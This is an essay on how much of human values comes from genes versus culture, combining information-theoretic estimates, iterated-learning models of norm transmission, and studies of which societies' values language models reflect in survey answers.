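Cofnas's explanation of liberalism implies that wealth and safety may have evoked the new values. But wealth can't easily explain why some attitudes changed so much more than others. Rosenfeld (2017) points out in *Moving a Mountain* that general explanations of liberalisation don't account for the unusual speed of change on gay rights. The share of Americans who thought that a poor woman who couldn't afford more children should have access to legal abortion fell from 48.9 per cent in 1972 to 43.9 per cent in 2016, despite more than four decades of economic growth. Republicans' support for same-sex marriage fell by 18 points between 2022 and 2026, although they did not become poor in that time.

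Wealth plays a larger role in international comparisons. In a 2024 study of World Values Survey data from 76 countries, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that values diverged overall between 1981 and 2022. If growing prosperity led everyone to the same values, countries should have become more alike as they grew richer. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, particularly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

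However, countries with similar income per head tended to have similar values throughout the period, as Cofnas would expect. Jackson and Medvedev also found that geographic proximity became a better predictor of similar values over time, so neighbouring countries were converging even as the world diverged. Neighbours may have learned from each other or gone through the same events. These results suggest that wealth encourages some values but doesn't guarantee that every rich country will adopt them.

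### Sympathy for more people

Another objection is that people may have an innate capacity for sympathy, and culture may have changed their behaviour only by changing whom they applied it to. The abolitionists' emblem showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", an appeal that relied on viewers already knowing how to treat a brother.

Rosenfeld's explanation of the change in American opinion partly supports this. He thinks Bill Clinton's promises during the 1992 presidential campaign had an effect, because until then almost every prominent politician who mentioned gay people had been hostile to them. But he also emphasises the large number of gay men and lesbians who came out in the 1990s. Many Americans learned that they already had a gay friend or relative, and those who did tended to become more supportive. They may simply have extended the sympathy they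 already felt for a friend to gay people in general.

Innate sympathy was probably necessary, since a campaign that showed people the suffering of slaves would have failed if they felt nothing about it. But sympathy doesn't determine how someone will try to help. In the 1950s, a kind person who learned that his brother was gay might have paid a psychiatrist to try to cure him. Fifty years later, an equally kind person might have campaigned for his brother's right to marry, because he had learned something different from other people about what would help.

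The objection does show that a large moral change may require little new information. "Let two men or two women marry" is a short instruction to someone who already knows what marriage is. A shift of 1.14 standard deviations in opinion therefore does not measure how much people had to learn.

### Cases chosen because they changed

People looking for examples of rapid moral change will choose same-sex marriage, slavery and foot-binding, and ignore the many views that stayed the same. Rosenfeld examined 483 attitudes from the General Social Survey and 187 from the American National Election Studies, each measured at least three times over ten years or more. Most were fairly stable. None had changed more, or more quickly, than support for same-sex marriage, so we can't judge from that case how changeable values are in general.

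The rapid change in views on same-sex marriage is a clear case, and enough on its own to show that genes did not fix those views. But nobody can work out culture's share of human values by adding up such cases, because there is no agreed list of all values to compare them with.

Views that stay stable while others change aren't necessarily innate. While Americans were changing their minds about same-sex couples, they still believed that a marriage joins two people, that both must consent and that they should be faithful to each other. But Tibetan women with two or three husbands learned that a marriage can join more than two people, so Americans probably learned the limit of two from other people too.

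## Estimating the information in genes and in culture

The rule that a marriage joins two people takes a few words to state, while the rules for dividing a whale in Lamalera might fill several pages. To find out whether culture supplies more of human values than genes do, we would have to measure both in the same unit. The natural choice is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities a message can distinguish. Two bits can distinguish four possibilities, as *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* explains, and ten bits 1,024.

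### Description length

The description length of something is the size, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A list of a million zeros has a very short description, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. The first million digits of pi look as random as the coin tosses, but a short program can calculate them.

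Conditional description length is the number of extra bits a program needs to describe one thing when another is already available. Describing the English Bible from scratch takes millions of bits. In 1631, London printers accidentally left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. Given a correct copy, describing that mistake takes only about 20 bits, enough to specify which of roughly 800,000 words to delete.

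Let K stand for description length, V for a person's values, I for the innate part of the generator, C for culture (not the shared environment, as in twin studies) and X for the rest of experience. Then:

K(V) ≤ K(I) + K(C | I) + K(X | I, C) + a constant

The vertical bar means "given". The length of a person's values is at most the length of the innate part, plus that of culture given the innate part, plus that of the rest of experience given both. The constant covers fixed instructions for combining the three parts. X has to include chance events, such as those that occur while the brain is growing.

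The compact view requires K(I) to be much smaller than K(V). The inequality allows this, because culture and experience can supply the remaining information. But it only sets a maximum for K(V). For example, a monk who memorised a whole library but cared only about silence would have values that take far less information to describe than his education.

Description length also ignores how long a program takes to run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) criticises standard measures of information for assuming an observer with unlimited computing power, and argues that computation can create information for anyone with less. Someone who can't calculate pi learns something new from a table of its digits. The same applies to values. With unlimited computing power, a short program could in principle simulate physics until it produced human history, though it would also have to specify where in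 the universe to look. Estimates of K(C | I) are useful only to people who can't rerun history, and they would be smaller if the innate part could recreate a culture by itself.

### The size of the genome

DNA has four bases, so each position holds at most two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Zheng and Meister (2024) reach nearly the same figure in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, but call it a vast overestimate of what genes contribute to the brain, because it assumes that every base independently controls some aspect of brain development and that every possible genome would produce a working brain.

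Biologists estimate how much of the genome is functional by looking for DNA that has changed less during evolution than expected by chance, presumably because natural selection removed harmful mutations. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* compared human DNA with that of 33 other mammals and found such constraint in about 215 million positions, or 7 per cent of the genome. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* used a different method and estimated 8.2 per cent. At two bits per position, these estimates imply 430 to 510 million bits, or 54 to 64 megabytes. That could be too high, since some positions in a constrained stretch can change harmlessly, or too low, since a comparison with other mammals can miss DNA that became useful only in recent human ancestors.

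Nobody knows how much of this concerns motivation. In the study that estimated 8.2 per cent, about 70 million of the constrained positions lay outside every known type of functional DNA the researchers considered. A viewer of the recorded lecture *the big picture of alignment talk part 1* summarised one argument for a low figure, which is that the genome is small, so the innate mechanisms that generate human values can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector.

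The size of the genome doesn't establish this by itself, because if a face detector took 10,000 bits, the constrained DNA would have room for about 50,000 of them. The case for a limit has to rest on the other work that genes do, such as building livers and bones, or on Turner's argument that genes can't access learned concepts.

### How much people learn

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how much an English speaker knows about the language by subtracting a learner's uncertainty after learning from their uncertainty before it.

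| Type of knowledge | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Frequency of words | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess is equivalent to learning about 1,900 bits a day for 18 years. Nearly all of this information is about the meanings of words. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that each meaning occupies a small region in a space of 300 dimensions. Learning where a meaning lies in that space takes about one bit per dimension, or 300 bits per word. This is the weakest part of the calculation because, as they admit, there is no accepted theory of meaning.

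Their low estimate for meanings shows how much K(C | I) depends on I. They assume that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to words. There are 40,000 × 39,999 × … × 1 ways to do that, and picking the right one takes 553,809 bits. Such a child would therefore need less than a twentieth as much information about meanings from other people. Children would likewise need less information about norms if they were born with concepts such as theft and incest.

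A language is only part of what people know. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult retains about a billion bits of learned information. According to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took sensitive tests minutes or days later. Many of the experiments also tested people who hadn't seen the material, to allow for lucky guesses. People retained about two bits per second whatever the material was. Merkle considers the lifetime total accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

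Zheng and Meister measured how fast people take in or act on information instead of how much they keep. A good typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is about ten bits per second. Memory competition records are about 5 bits per second for binary digits and about 18 for a shuffled pack of cards. Most of their other examples are also near ten, though reading and recognising objects can reach 45 or 50.

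Someone who took in ten bits per second for 16 hours a day would acquire about 4.2 billion bits in 20 years, or roughly 525 megabytes. This assumes they always learned at full speed, never forgot anything and never heard the same thing twice. A child who hears "don't hit your sister" for the hundredth time learns very little, so the true figure should be much lower.

On the other hand, the rate may leave out some of what a child learns. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so pressing the right key slightly harder adds nothing. A child at dinner has no fixed task and might learn from a parent's tone of voice. *The restless brain* puts the capacity of conscious awareness at 100 bits per second or less, which would raise the 20-year total to at most 42 billion bits. Landauer's two bits per second would reduce it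 to about 840 million. The plausible estimates therefore differ by a factor of 50, and none of them separates out the bits that concern values.

Counting synapses, the connections between brain cells, gives a far larger number. The brain has about 100 trillion of them, and at five bits each they could hold about 500 trillion bits. Zheng and Meister consider this another vast overestimate, because it treats every combination of connections as a possible brain. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) lists reasons to doubt that synapses store lasting memories at all. For example, every two weeks the hippocampus, a region important for memory, replaces most of the tiny spines that mark its connections.

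### Why the totals don't settle the matter

| Quantity | Bits | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 6.2 billion | 775 |
| Constrained part of the genome | 430–510 million | 54–64 |
| Knowledge of English | 12.5 million | 1.6 |
| An adult's memory (Landauer) | about 1 billion | about 125 |
| 20 years at 10 bits per second | 4.2 billion | 525 |

These figures can favor either genes or culture, depending on which ones are compared. Twenty years of learning provides at least eight times as much information as the constrained part of the genome, but only two-thirds as much as the whole genome. Knowledge of English contains very little information by comparison. Much of what people learn, such as the way to the river, comes from their own experience rather than from other people.

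Most of the genome has nothing to do with values, and neither does most of culture, so a fair comparison would include only innate drives and social norms. Byrnes has suggested that the innate circuitry that steers the brain amounts to thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Suppose that both the pseudocode and a written description of the norms contain about one bit per character, as English text does. If the pseudocode has 5,000 lines of 40 characters, the drives would take 200,000 bits. If a society's norms would fill 1,000 pages of 2,000 characters, they would take two million bits, or ten times as much.

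But if the norms filled only 100 pages, the two would be equal. Nobody has written out either the pseudocode or all the norms of any society. Both figures also assume a reader who already knows the language, whereas a child has to learn what "cousin" means as well as whether people may marry their cousins. If the meanings of moral and family words count as part of a society's values, 1,000 such words at 300 bits each would add 300,000 bits to culture's total.

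Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a good explanation of how culture could have grown so quickly. Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genome once. He estimates that even if people passed on only one part in 10,000 of what they had learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. This difference in speed doesn't show how large culture is compared with the genome, which has had hundreds of millions of years to accumulate information. Most of what people have passed on is also knowledge of how to do things, rather than values.

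Even an exact count of bits would not measure causal importance. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for all of English syntax is 697 bits, less than they allow for three ordinary words. Yet an English speaker would hardly notice forgetting three words, but without syntax couldn't tell who did what to whom in a sentence. Similarly, the omission of "not" from a commandment in a 1631 Bible changed only about 20 bits but reversed the commandment's meaning.

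Experience can also have large effects with few bits. In an experiment that Zheng and Meister describe, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the visual part of the kittens' brains partly reorganised. The kittens saw only lines oriented within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only about two bits. Similarly, a drive such as the wish for approval may take few bits to specify, yet a child without it might learn hardly any of the thousand pages. Drives can therefore matter as much as culture despite their shorter description, but that wouldn't mean they contain the norms.

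### Specifying a culture and picking one out

If the world has about 7,000 cultures, roughly as many as it has languages, 13 bits are enough to pick one, because 2¹³ is 8,192. An anthropologist with a complete library could use those 13 bits as a shelf number to find the volume on Lamalera, but the number would be useless without the library. Similarly, choosing a song in Tooby and Cosmides's jukebox takes few bits because the songs are already stored inside. Specifying a culture, however, means supplying the contents of its volume, which takes as many bits as are needed to encode them.

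A child's genome doesn't have to contain even the 13 bits, because the child's birthplace determines which society it learns from. The genome only needs something like "learn the rules of the people around you", which is short and the same for every child. But this disposition produces a Lamaleran's values only in Lamalera, where other people already have them, so counting only the disposition makes the generator of human values look more compact than it is. In symbols, K(V | the society) can be small even when K(V) is large.

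*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured a similar difference in language models. The hypothesis is that a model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text, and that later training mainly makes those abilities easier to use. The researchers defined a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that performs it to a given standard, then estimated that length for programs that could use a pretrained model. A few kilobytes (a kilobyte is about half a page of text) could be enough for strong performance in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions.

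Those programs are short only because they rely on an already trained model, which is vastly larger. After pretraining alone, high performance often still required programs of megabytes or gigabytes, whereas after further training less than a kilobyte was enough. So a model can contain an ability and still need a long program to bring it out. The tasks did not include moral judgement, so the experiment illustrates the distinction but does not measure how many bits it would take to pick out a set of values.

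Which quantity matters depends on whether the culture is available to consult. Someone who wants to know how Lamalerans divide a whale can go there and ask, so they need only enough information to find the place, whereas producing the same rules on an empty planet would require all the information in them.

### Does a genetic bottleneck keep values simple?

The 2026 essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values must be fairly simple, whatever culture adds. It proposes that evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels, so that a tiny genetic change could adjust one kind of behaviour without disrupting the rest. Inconsistent values would be a sign of this compression. The essay claims that without such a bottleneck, nobody could learn what people value by observing them.

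The claim relies on a formula from the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, who studied how a machine can learn from an expert's behaviour. The machine assumes that the expert is pursuing a weighted mixture of k features, such as speed and safety in driving. It will do nearly as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

m ≥ 2k ÷ (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k ÷ δ)

Here ε is the acceptable error (0.1 in the essay), δ is the acceptable chance of failure (0.05), and γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. With γ at 0.99, or about 100 steps ahead, 1,000 features require about 21 billion demonstrations and ten features require about 120 million. The essay concludes that we are "doomed" if values have 1,000 dimensions, though its author is confident only in the direction of the argument, not the numbers.

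However, Abbeel and Ng proved only that this many demonstrations is enough, and a learner may need fewer. The formula also assumes that the learner already has the features. If "honours the family" were one of ten features, the learner would have to work out only how much weight the expert gives it, because somebody would already have specified how to recognise whether the family is honoured. So k can be small even if each feature takes a very long description.

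The same problem affects the evidence from language models. The essay cites a study in which four components of a model's internal activity, accounting for about 15 per cent of the variance, reproduced nearly the full effect of training on human preferences. A reader added that one or a few directions in that activity often seem to control whether a model behaves badly in general. Another replied that models probably also have only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien with one 16-bit number. The direction works because the rest of the model already contains the concept.

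The first reader accepted much of this but pointed out that some of these models have only eight billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a decent approximation of goodness must fit into eight gigabytes along with everything else the model has learned. That limit is still ten times the size of the whole human genome, so it gives the compact view little support.

In the most important reply, which concerns the bottleneck itself, one commenter argued that simple reward functions in the brain can produce complicated values, because what a mind learns also depends on its data, and a human childhood supplies a lot of complicated data. An AI with a simple training objective can learn complicated things from its data in the same way. In the inequality, a small K(I) doesn't limit K(V) as long as the other terms can be large. The commenter agreed that values tend somewhat towards simplicity,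 but attributed this to learning, since any effective learning method must favour simple solutions. On that view, the tendency would exist even without a genetic bottleneck, and would simplify what people take from culture as well as what they get from their drives.

The essay proposes asking people to choose between pairs of options that involve values and measuring how quickly their other choices become predictable. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions should improve quickly at first and then level off after roughly 150 comparisons. But that result would show only that people in the sample differ from one another in about ten ways. If they had all grown up with the same thousand pages of norms, those norms would affect every answer without increasing the number of dimensions.

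## Whether culture could be regenerated from innate drives

The best reply to the cultural objection is that people made all of their culture themselves, starting from distant ancestors who had no norms. They made it with innate drives, an ability to learn and whatever they found around them, so enough people with the same drives might make it again if they had enough time. A description of the generator of human values could then leave culture out, because culture would be one of the things it produces.

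### Children raised without a culture

Suppose 5,000 unrelated babies grow up on a fertile island. Caretakers feed and comfort them but never speak, gesture or enforce rules, and they leave once the children can look after themselves. Nobody could do this to real children, so any account of what would happen is partly guesswork.

Some values would probably appear in the first generation. The children would become attached to their companions, resent being hit and sympathize with a friend in pain. They would also quarrel over food and need some way to settle it. If Henrich is right that much of our ability to learn norms is innate, they might start treating accidental habits as rules. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a game wrongly, and these children would soon invent their own games and object when someone broke the rules.

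Rules about relatives would take longer to develop because the founders have no known relatives. The first siblings on the island would be the founders' children, and the first cousins their grandchildren. Nobody could object to a marriage between cousins until that third generation, and a rule that distinguishes a mother's brother's daughter from a father's brother's daughter could hardly come earlier.

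Other values depend on institutions. An islander can't think it wrong to forge a will, for example, before wills exist. Boyd and Richerson think complex institutions build up as gradually as even fairly simple tools do, such as the magnetic compass. Chinese diviners placed spoons of magnetic stone on a smooth surface, and sailors later floated magnetised needles on water. Someone then mounted the needle on a pin, and Europeans added a card marked with 32 points. This took centuries and involved people across Eurasia. Our species existed for more than 200,000 years before anyone farmed, so "enough time" could be very long.

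### Deaf children in Managua

The nearest human case comes from Nicaragua. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and used gestures that only their families understood. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, mostly without success. But the children started signing to each other, and within a few years they had the beginnings of a new language.

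Later arrivals learned to sign from the older children and changed the signing as they did. In 2004 the psychologist Ann Senghas and her colleagues compared how signers of different ages described a character rolling down a hill. The oldest signers often showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. Younger ones usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs can be recombined to describe other events, as words can in established languages.

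The new language may also have affected how people understood each other. Jennie Pyers and Senghas reported in 2009 that older signers, who had fewer signs for thinking and knowing, were worse than younger ones at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. The older signers improved as they learned more of these signs. Judging whether a wrongdoer made an honest mistake takes a similar ability, so the islanders might be slow to develop some kinds of moral judgement even if they had all the necessary drives.

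The Managua children are good evidence that a group can create a language when nobody gives it one, since theirs was neither Spanish nor the sign language of any other country. They are much weaker evidence about values, because they already lived in a culture. They went home every day to hearing families, who showed them what to eat, whom to obey and how to behave in church.

### Isolated zebra finches

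Researchers can remove a culture more completely from birds. Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating adult males. A male that never hears one develops an abnormal song, with long or stuttered notes and an irregular rhythm. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) housed each of 13 young males with one of these isolated birds as his only tutor.

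The pupils usually copied all of the tutor's notes, but they changed the abnormal ones. They reproduced short notes accurately and shortened notes of more than about 230 milliseconds. One pupil cut a note from 367 milliseconds to 243. If a single note dominated the tutor's song, pupils reduced its share to between 20 and 30 per cent. Some pupils then became tutors, and after three or four generations the songs were close to normal, although they still differed reliably from normal songs in how long the sound stayed the same. A small colony founded by one isolated male and three females developed in much the same way.

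The pupils were unrelated to their tutors, so they can't have inherited the improvements from them. Their own learning biases must have pulled the song back towards the normal type. *Statistical learning in songbirds* (Fehér, Ljubičić and colleagues, 2017) found that a bird can do some of this alone. The researchers raised 12 pairs of brothers in isolation and let one brother in each pair peck a key to hear recordings of his own recent singing. These birds developed clearer and more stable notes than their brothers, so isolated finches sing abnormally partly because they have nothing to imitate. One isolated child would therefore be a poor test of what human drives can produce, and an island of children would be a much better one.

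But each male zebra finch sings his own version of the normal song, and the finches recovered only the general type, not any particular song their ancestors had sung. Restoring a particular song was harder for conservationists. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* describes an attempt to teach zoo-bred regent honeyeaters, an Australian species, the song of wild birds in the Blue Mountains. At first, only two males in the zoo population sang it, both from the wild. No young bird learned it in the first year, with or without a tutor or recordings. After the researchers improved the tutoring, 42 per cent of the males sang it.

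### Chains of learners

The finches passed their song down a chain by iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the behaviour of the previous one. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically what such chains eventually produce. Their learners start with a bias that makes some possibilities easier to accept than others, and revise it using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

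Suppose a people could have either of two norms. Under norm A, a hunter shares a large kill with the whole camp, and under norm B his family keeps it. Children are innately biased towards A, giving it a probability of 60 per cent before they observe anyone. Each child then watches one adult on one occasion, and adults follow their own norm 95 per cent of the time. A child who sees a hunter share should raise the probability of A to 97 per cent, and a child who sees a family keep the meat should lower it to 7 per cent.

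Griffiths and Kalish first assume that learners sample from their beliefs, so a child who gives A a probability of 7 per cent adopts it 7 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of the adults hold A, 59 per cent of the children will see sharing and 41 per cent won't. The share of children who adopt A is then

0.59 × 0.966 + 0.41 × 0.073 = 0.60

which is the same as before. From any other starting point, the share moves towards 60 per cent. Griffiths and Kalish prove that this holds in general: chains of learners who sample end up reflecting the learners' biases, whatever the first learner believed. The reason is that the starting point is a single piece of evidence, while the bias has a fresh effect in every generation.

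How long this takes depends on how accurately each generation copies the last. Let e be the chance that a learner ignores the previous generation's norm and picks one by innate bias alone. The learner then switches from A to B with probability 0.4e and from B to A with probability 0.6e. These flows balance when 60 per cent hold A. The share that holds A after n generations is

0.6 + (starting share − 0.6) × (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

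so the trace of the starting point shrinks by a factor of 1 − e each time. The table shows what happens if everyone starts with B.

| Generations | Share with A if e = 0.2 | Share with A if e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 29% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 54% | 5.7% |
| 69 | 60% | 30% |

If e is 0.2, half of the original difference disappears in about three generations, or less than 80 years. If e is 0.01, this takes about 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years. If learners copied perfectly, e would be zero and the people would keep B forever.

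In the hunting example, e is just under 0.2. If a child watched five separate occasions instead of one, e would fall to about 0.005, and half of the difference would survive for almost 4,000 years. Real children see their elders' norms in action thousands of times. Fehér and colleagues estimated how closely the general sound of a finch pupil's song followed its tutor's, and got a slope of 0.86. This corresponds roughly to an e of 0.14. Finches may therefore lose the traces of their history much faster than people do, so although they are an encouraging example for the reply, they are perhaps not representative.

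The proof supports the reply only if the learners' biases are innate. Griffiths and Kalish warn that a bias can also come from limited memory, a general way of learning or what someone has learned about other subjects. For example, a child who already believes that spirits own the forest may find it easier to learn that hunters must share. In an experiment in Kalish (2007), people learned how one quantity depended on another, and each person's answers became the next person's examples. The answers came to reflect the learners' biases, as the theory predicts. But the learners had grown up in a modern society, so some of those biases may have come from school.

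### Strong norms from weak biases

Learners might not sample possibilities in proportion to how probable they think each one is. A child who thinks B has a 93 per cent chance of being the local norm could simply adopt B. Griffiths and Kalish show that if learners always choose the most likely possibility, the outcome of the chain need not match their bias.

Suppose that half of what children see fits either norm, perhaps because the hunter caught only enough for one family. A child who sees this can rely only on the innate bias, and so always chooses A. Under the formula Griffiths and Kalish derive, the chain settles at about 95 per cent A, whether the bias is 0.51, 0.6 or 0.9, because only its direction matters. If everything the children saw distinguished the two norms, however, the chain would settle at 50 per cent and the bias would have no effect.

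Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) conclude in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universals. An earlier paper of the same title, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives an example using simplified languages with four meanings, each of which can follow any of four patterns. Learners slightly prefer regular languages, so a language with one pattern throughout is initially 1.7 times as likely as one with four different patterns. Completely regular languages together start with about 2 per cent of the probability, but end up with about 84 per cent if each learner hears just three examples.

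Cultural transmission could make even a slight innate preference for helping one's family nearly universal. This helps the compact view, because people on the island might arrive at the same broad themes again without a strong drive towards each one. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes a simulation in which genes and languages evolve together. Whether the population began with a rigid innate constraint or no preference at all, it ended with a very weak bias and a language type that almost everyone shared. A widespread norm therefore isn't good evidence of a strong innate drive.

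These results apply much more directly to languages than to morals, because people choose norms partly because they like the consequences, and none of the models includes this. The effect of a bias is also hard to predict. In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) found in models and experiments that a weak bias can strongly affect a language, and that a strong bias can have little or no effect.

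### Norms that keep themselves going

In a chain, each child learns from one adult, whereas real children learn from many. Smith (2009) changed this assumption in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* and got a very different result. His learners have the same bias of 0.6 and error rate of 5 per cent, and they sample from their beliefs. But each sees three actions, which may come from three different people, and has to settle on one norm.

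Learners are now disproportionately likely to adopt whatever is more common, so a small majority grows in each generation. The outcome therefore depends on where the population starts, instead of settling at 60 per cent. If more than about 45 per cent hold A at the start, A takes over almost completely. If fewer do, B ends up with about 97 per cent, even though every child innately prefers A. Two islands with identical children could end up with opposite norms because of an accident in the first few years, and neither would drift back.

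Smith points out that his learners don't realise the people they watch may follow different norms. Learners who did might behave more like those in Griffiths and Kalish's chains. Smith's model still seems closer to the island than a chain does, because a child in a group of thousands would have more than one person to copy.

Punishment can have a similar effect. In 1992 Boyd and Richerson published a model in which people punish those who break a norm and also those who fail to punish. Suppose a person loses 1 unit by following the norm and half a unit by punishing someone. Anyone who breaks the norm or fails to punish loses 3 units to other people's punishment. Each person then does best to follow the norm and to punish, whatever the norm requires and even if it benefits nobody. If nobody else punished, a person who followed the norm would lose 1 unit without avoiding any punishment. Universal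 punishment and no punishment are both stable.

On this model, people could keep enforcing almost any rule, even one that most of them privately disliked. Mackie's account of foot-binding has the same structure, with the marriage market in place of punishment. But a group whose norms ruin it may disappear, and a rule that harms people more than any punishment for breaking it will not last. It is harder to explain how enough people start enforcing a rule, and innate drives might matter most at that stage. Once enforcement begins, it keeps e low because a child who prefers A learns that going along with B is safer.

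### Some human culture or ours

The reply is most convincing about broad themes. When Spanish soldiers reached the Aztec capital in 1519, the peoples of the Americas and Eurasia had been almost entirely separate for more than 10,000 years. Yet the soldiers found markets, courts, schools, priests and taxes there. Neither side had copied these from the other, and the culture of their remote common ancestors had included none of them, except perhaps some kind of priest. People in large settled populations seem to invent such things repeatedly. Both societies also killed people for religious reasons, although the Spaniards, whose country burned heretics, were horrified by the Aztec belief in a duty to sacrifice human beings to the gods.

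Even if chains of learners did return to their innate biases, the islanders might not return to our norms. With a bias of 0.6 to 0.4, A would appear on about 60 per cent of islands, but any one island could have either norm. Two islands that had lost all trace of their starting points would agree about sharing meat only 52 per cent of the time. They would agree on all of ten independent norms of this kind about once in 700 attempts. If transmission amplified each bias to 95 per cent, they would agree on all ten about 37 per cent of the time.

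The same point applies to description length. Knowing that A has a 60 per cent chance reduces the information needed to specify a society's norm only from one bit to 0.97 bits, so nearly all of the information still has to come from the society's history. At 95 per cent, it falls to 0.29 bits. Innate drives therefore supply much of the information for norms with a strong and consistent bias behind them, but probably almost none for a sailmaker's share of a whale.

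History can also limit what later generations are able to learn. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* presents a model of how populations come to name colours, in which each language's past adds constraints that aren't biological. Morality probably works like this too. People who thought of land as belonging to a clan would find some later inheritance rules natural and others very hard to understand, and each new rule would affect the next. The islanders might oppose cruelty without producing anything like the British campaign against slavery, which depended on a particular religion, a particular empire and a lost war.

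Within a few generations of having relatives they could marry, the islanders would almost certainly have rules about marriage. Some islands would forbid marriage between cousins, and others might expect it. Nobody could work out from these rules what people in Madrid or Muscat think of cousin marriage without asking people there.

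## Which cultures' values language models absorb

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict vast amounts of text written by people in many different societies. It can learn what people in Madrid and Muscat think about marriage, for example, because many of them have written about it. But the text is only a partial record of these societies' cultures.

### What the written record leaves out

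People seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. A Lamaleran parent has little reason to publish the rules for dividing a whale, and an anthropologist who publishes them will select what seems interesting to other anthropologists. Some customs, such as how long to wait before visiting a bereaved neighbour, are never put into words.

Published text also gives a poor idea of how people behave. Sermons and law books describe how people ought to act, while newspapers report unusually bad conduct. Someone who read only that the Hadza share their meat wouldn't know that hunters sometimes try to avoid sharing.

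The people who write are not typical either. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out that people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are less likely to be literate or to use the Internet, and that AI companies have more trouble obtaining what they do write. English is also heavily overrepresented in language technology. Much of what a model learns about a small society may therefore come from foreigners writing in English.

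Researchers can't count what was never written down, but they can ask a model questions that people in many countries have answered and see whose answers the model's most resemble.

### Giving a model a survey

The usual source of questions is the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults around the world. Ten of its questions, on subjects such as trust, God, national pride and abortion, form the basis of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. Each country gets two scores. The horizontal one runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The vertical one runs from traditional to secular values. If a model answers the same ten questions, researchers can place it on the map and calculate its distance from any country:

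d = √((x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)² + (y<sub>1</sub> − y<sub>2</sub>)²)

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the values expressed by five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with those of 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", and tried ten versions of this instruction on all but GPT-3. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On the study's measure of cultural distance, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

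Atari and colleagues used many more questions, comparing GPT's answers on 262 survey variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They sampled 1,000 answers from the model for each question. The closest matches were the United States and Uruguay, and Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT's answers were less similar to a nation's as that distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70. But on two of the main dimensions of variation in the data, GPT was an outlier among all the nations.

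The instruction to answer as an average human being makes these results harder to interpret. A model that gives typically Finnish answers has produced an inaccurate estimate of the average person's views. That could be because it has absorbed Western values, or because its training data contained too little about everyone else.

### What survives a change of wording

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether language models' answers to survey questions depend on how researchers ask them. They gave 180 questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reversed the order of the options or had the models reply with an option's text instead of its number. These trivial changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of answers across the 15 countries in the comparison, which was 0.114 on a scale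 from 0 to 1.

A re-examination of the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others showed that the result depended on the answer options. GPT-4o ranked the countries when it had to prefer one country's people, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available.

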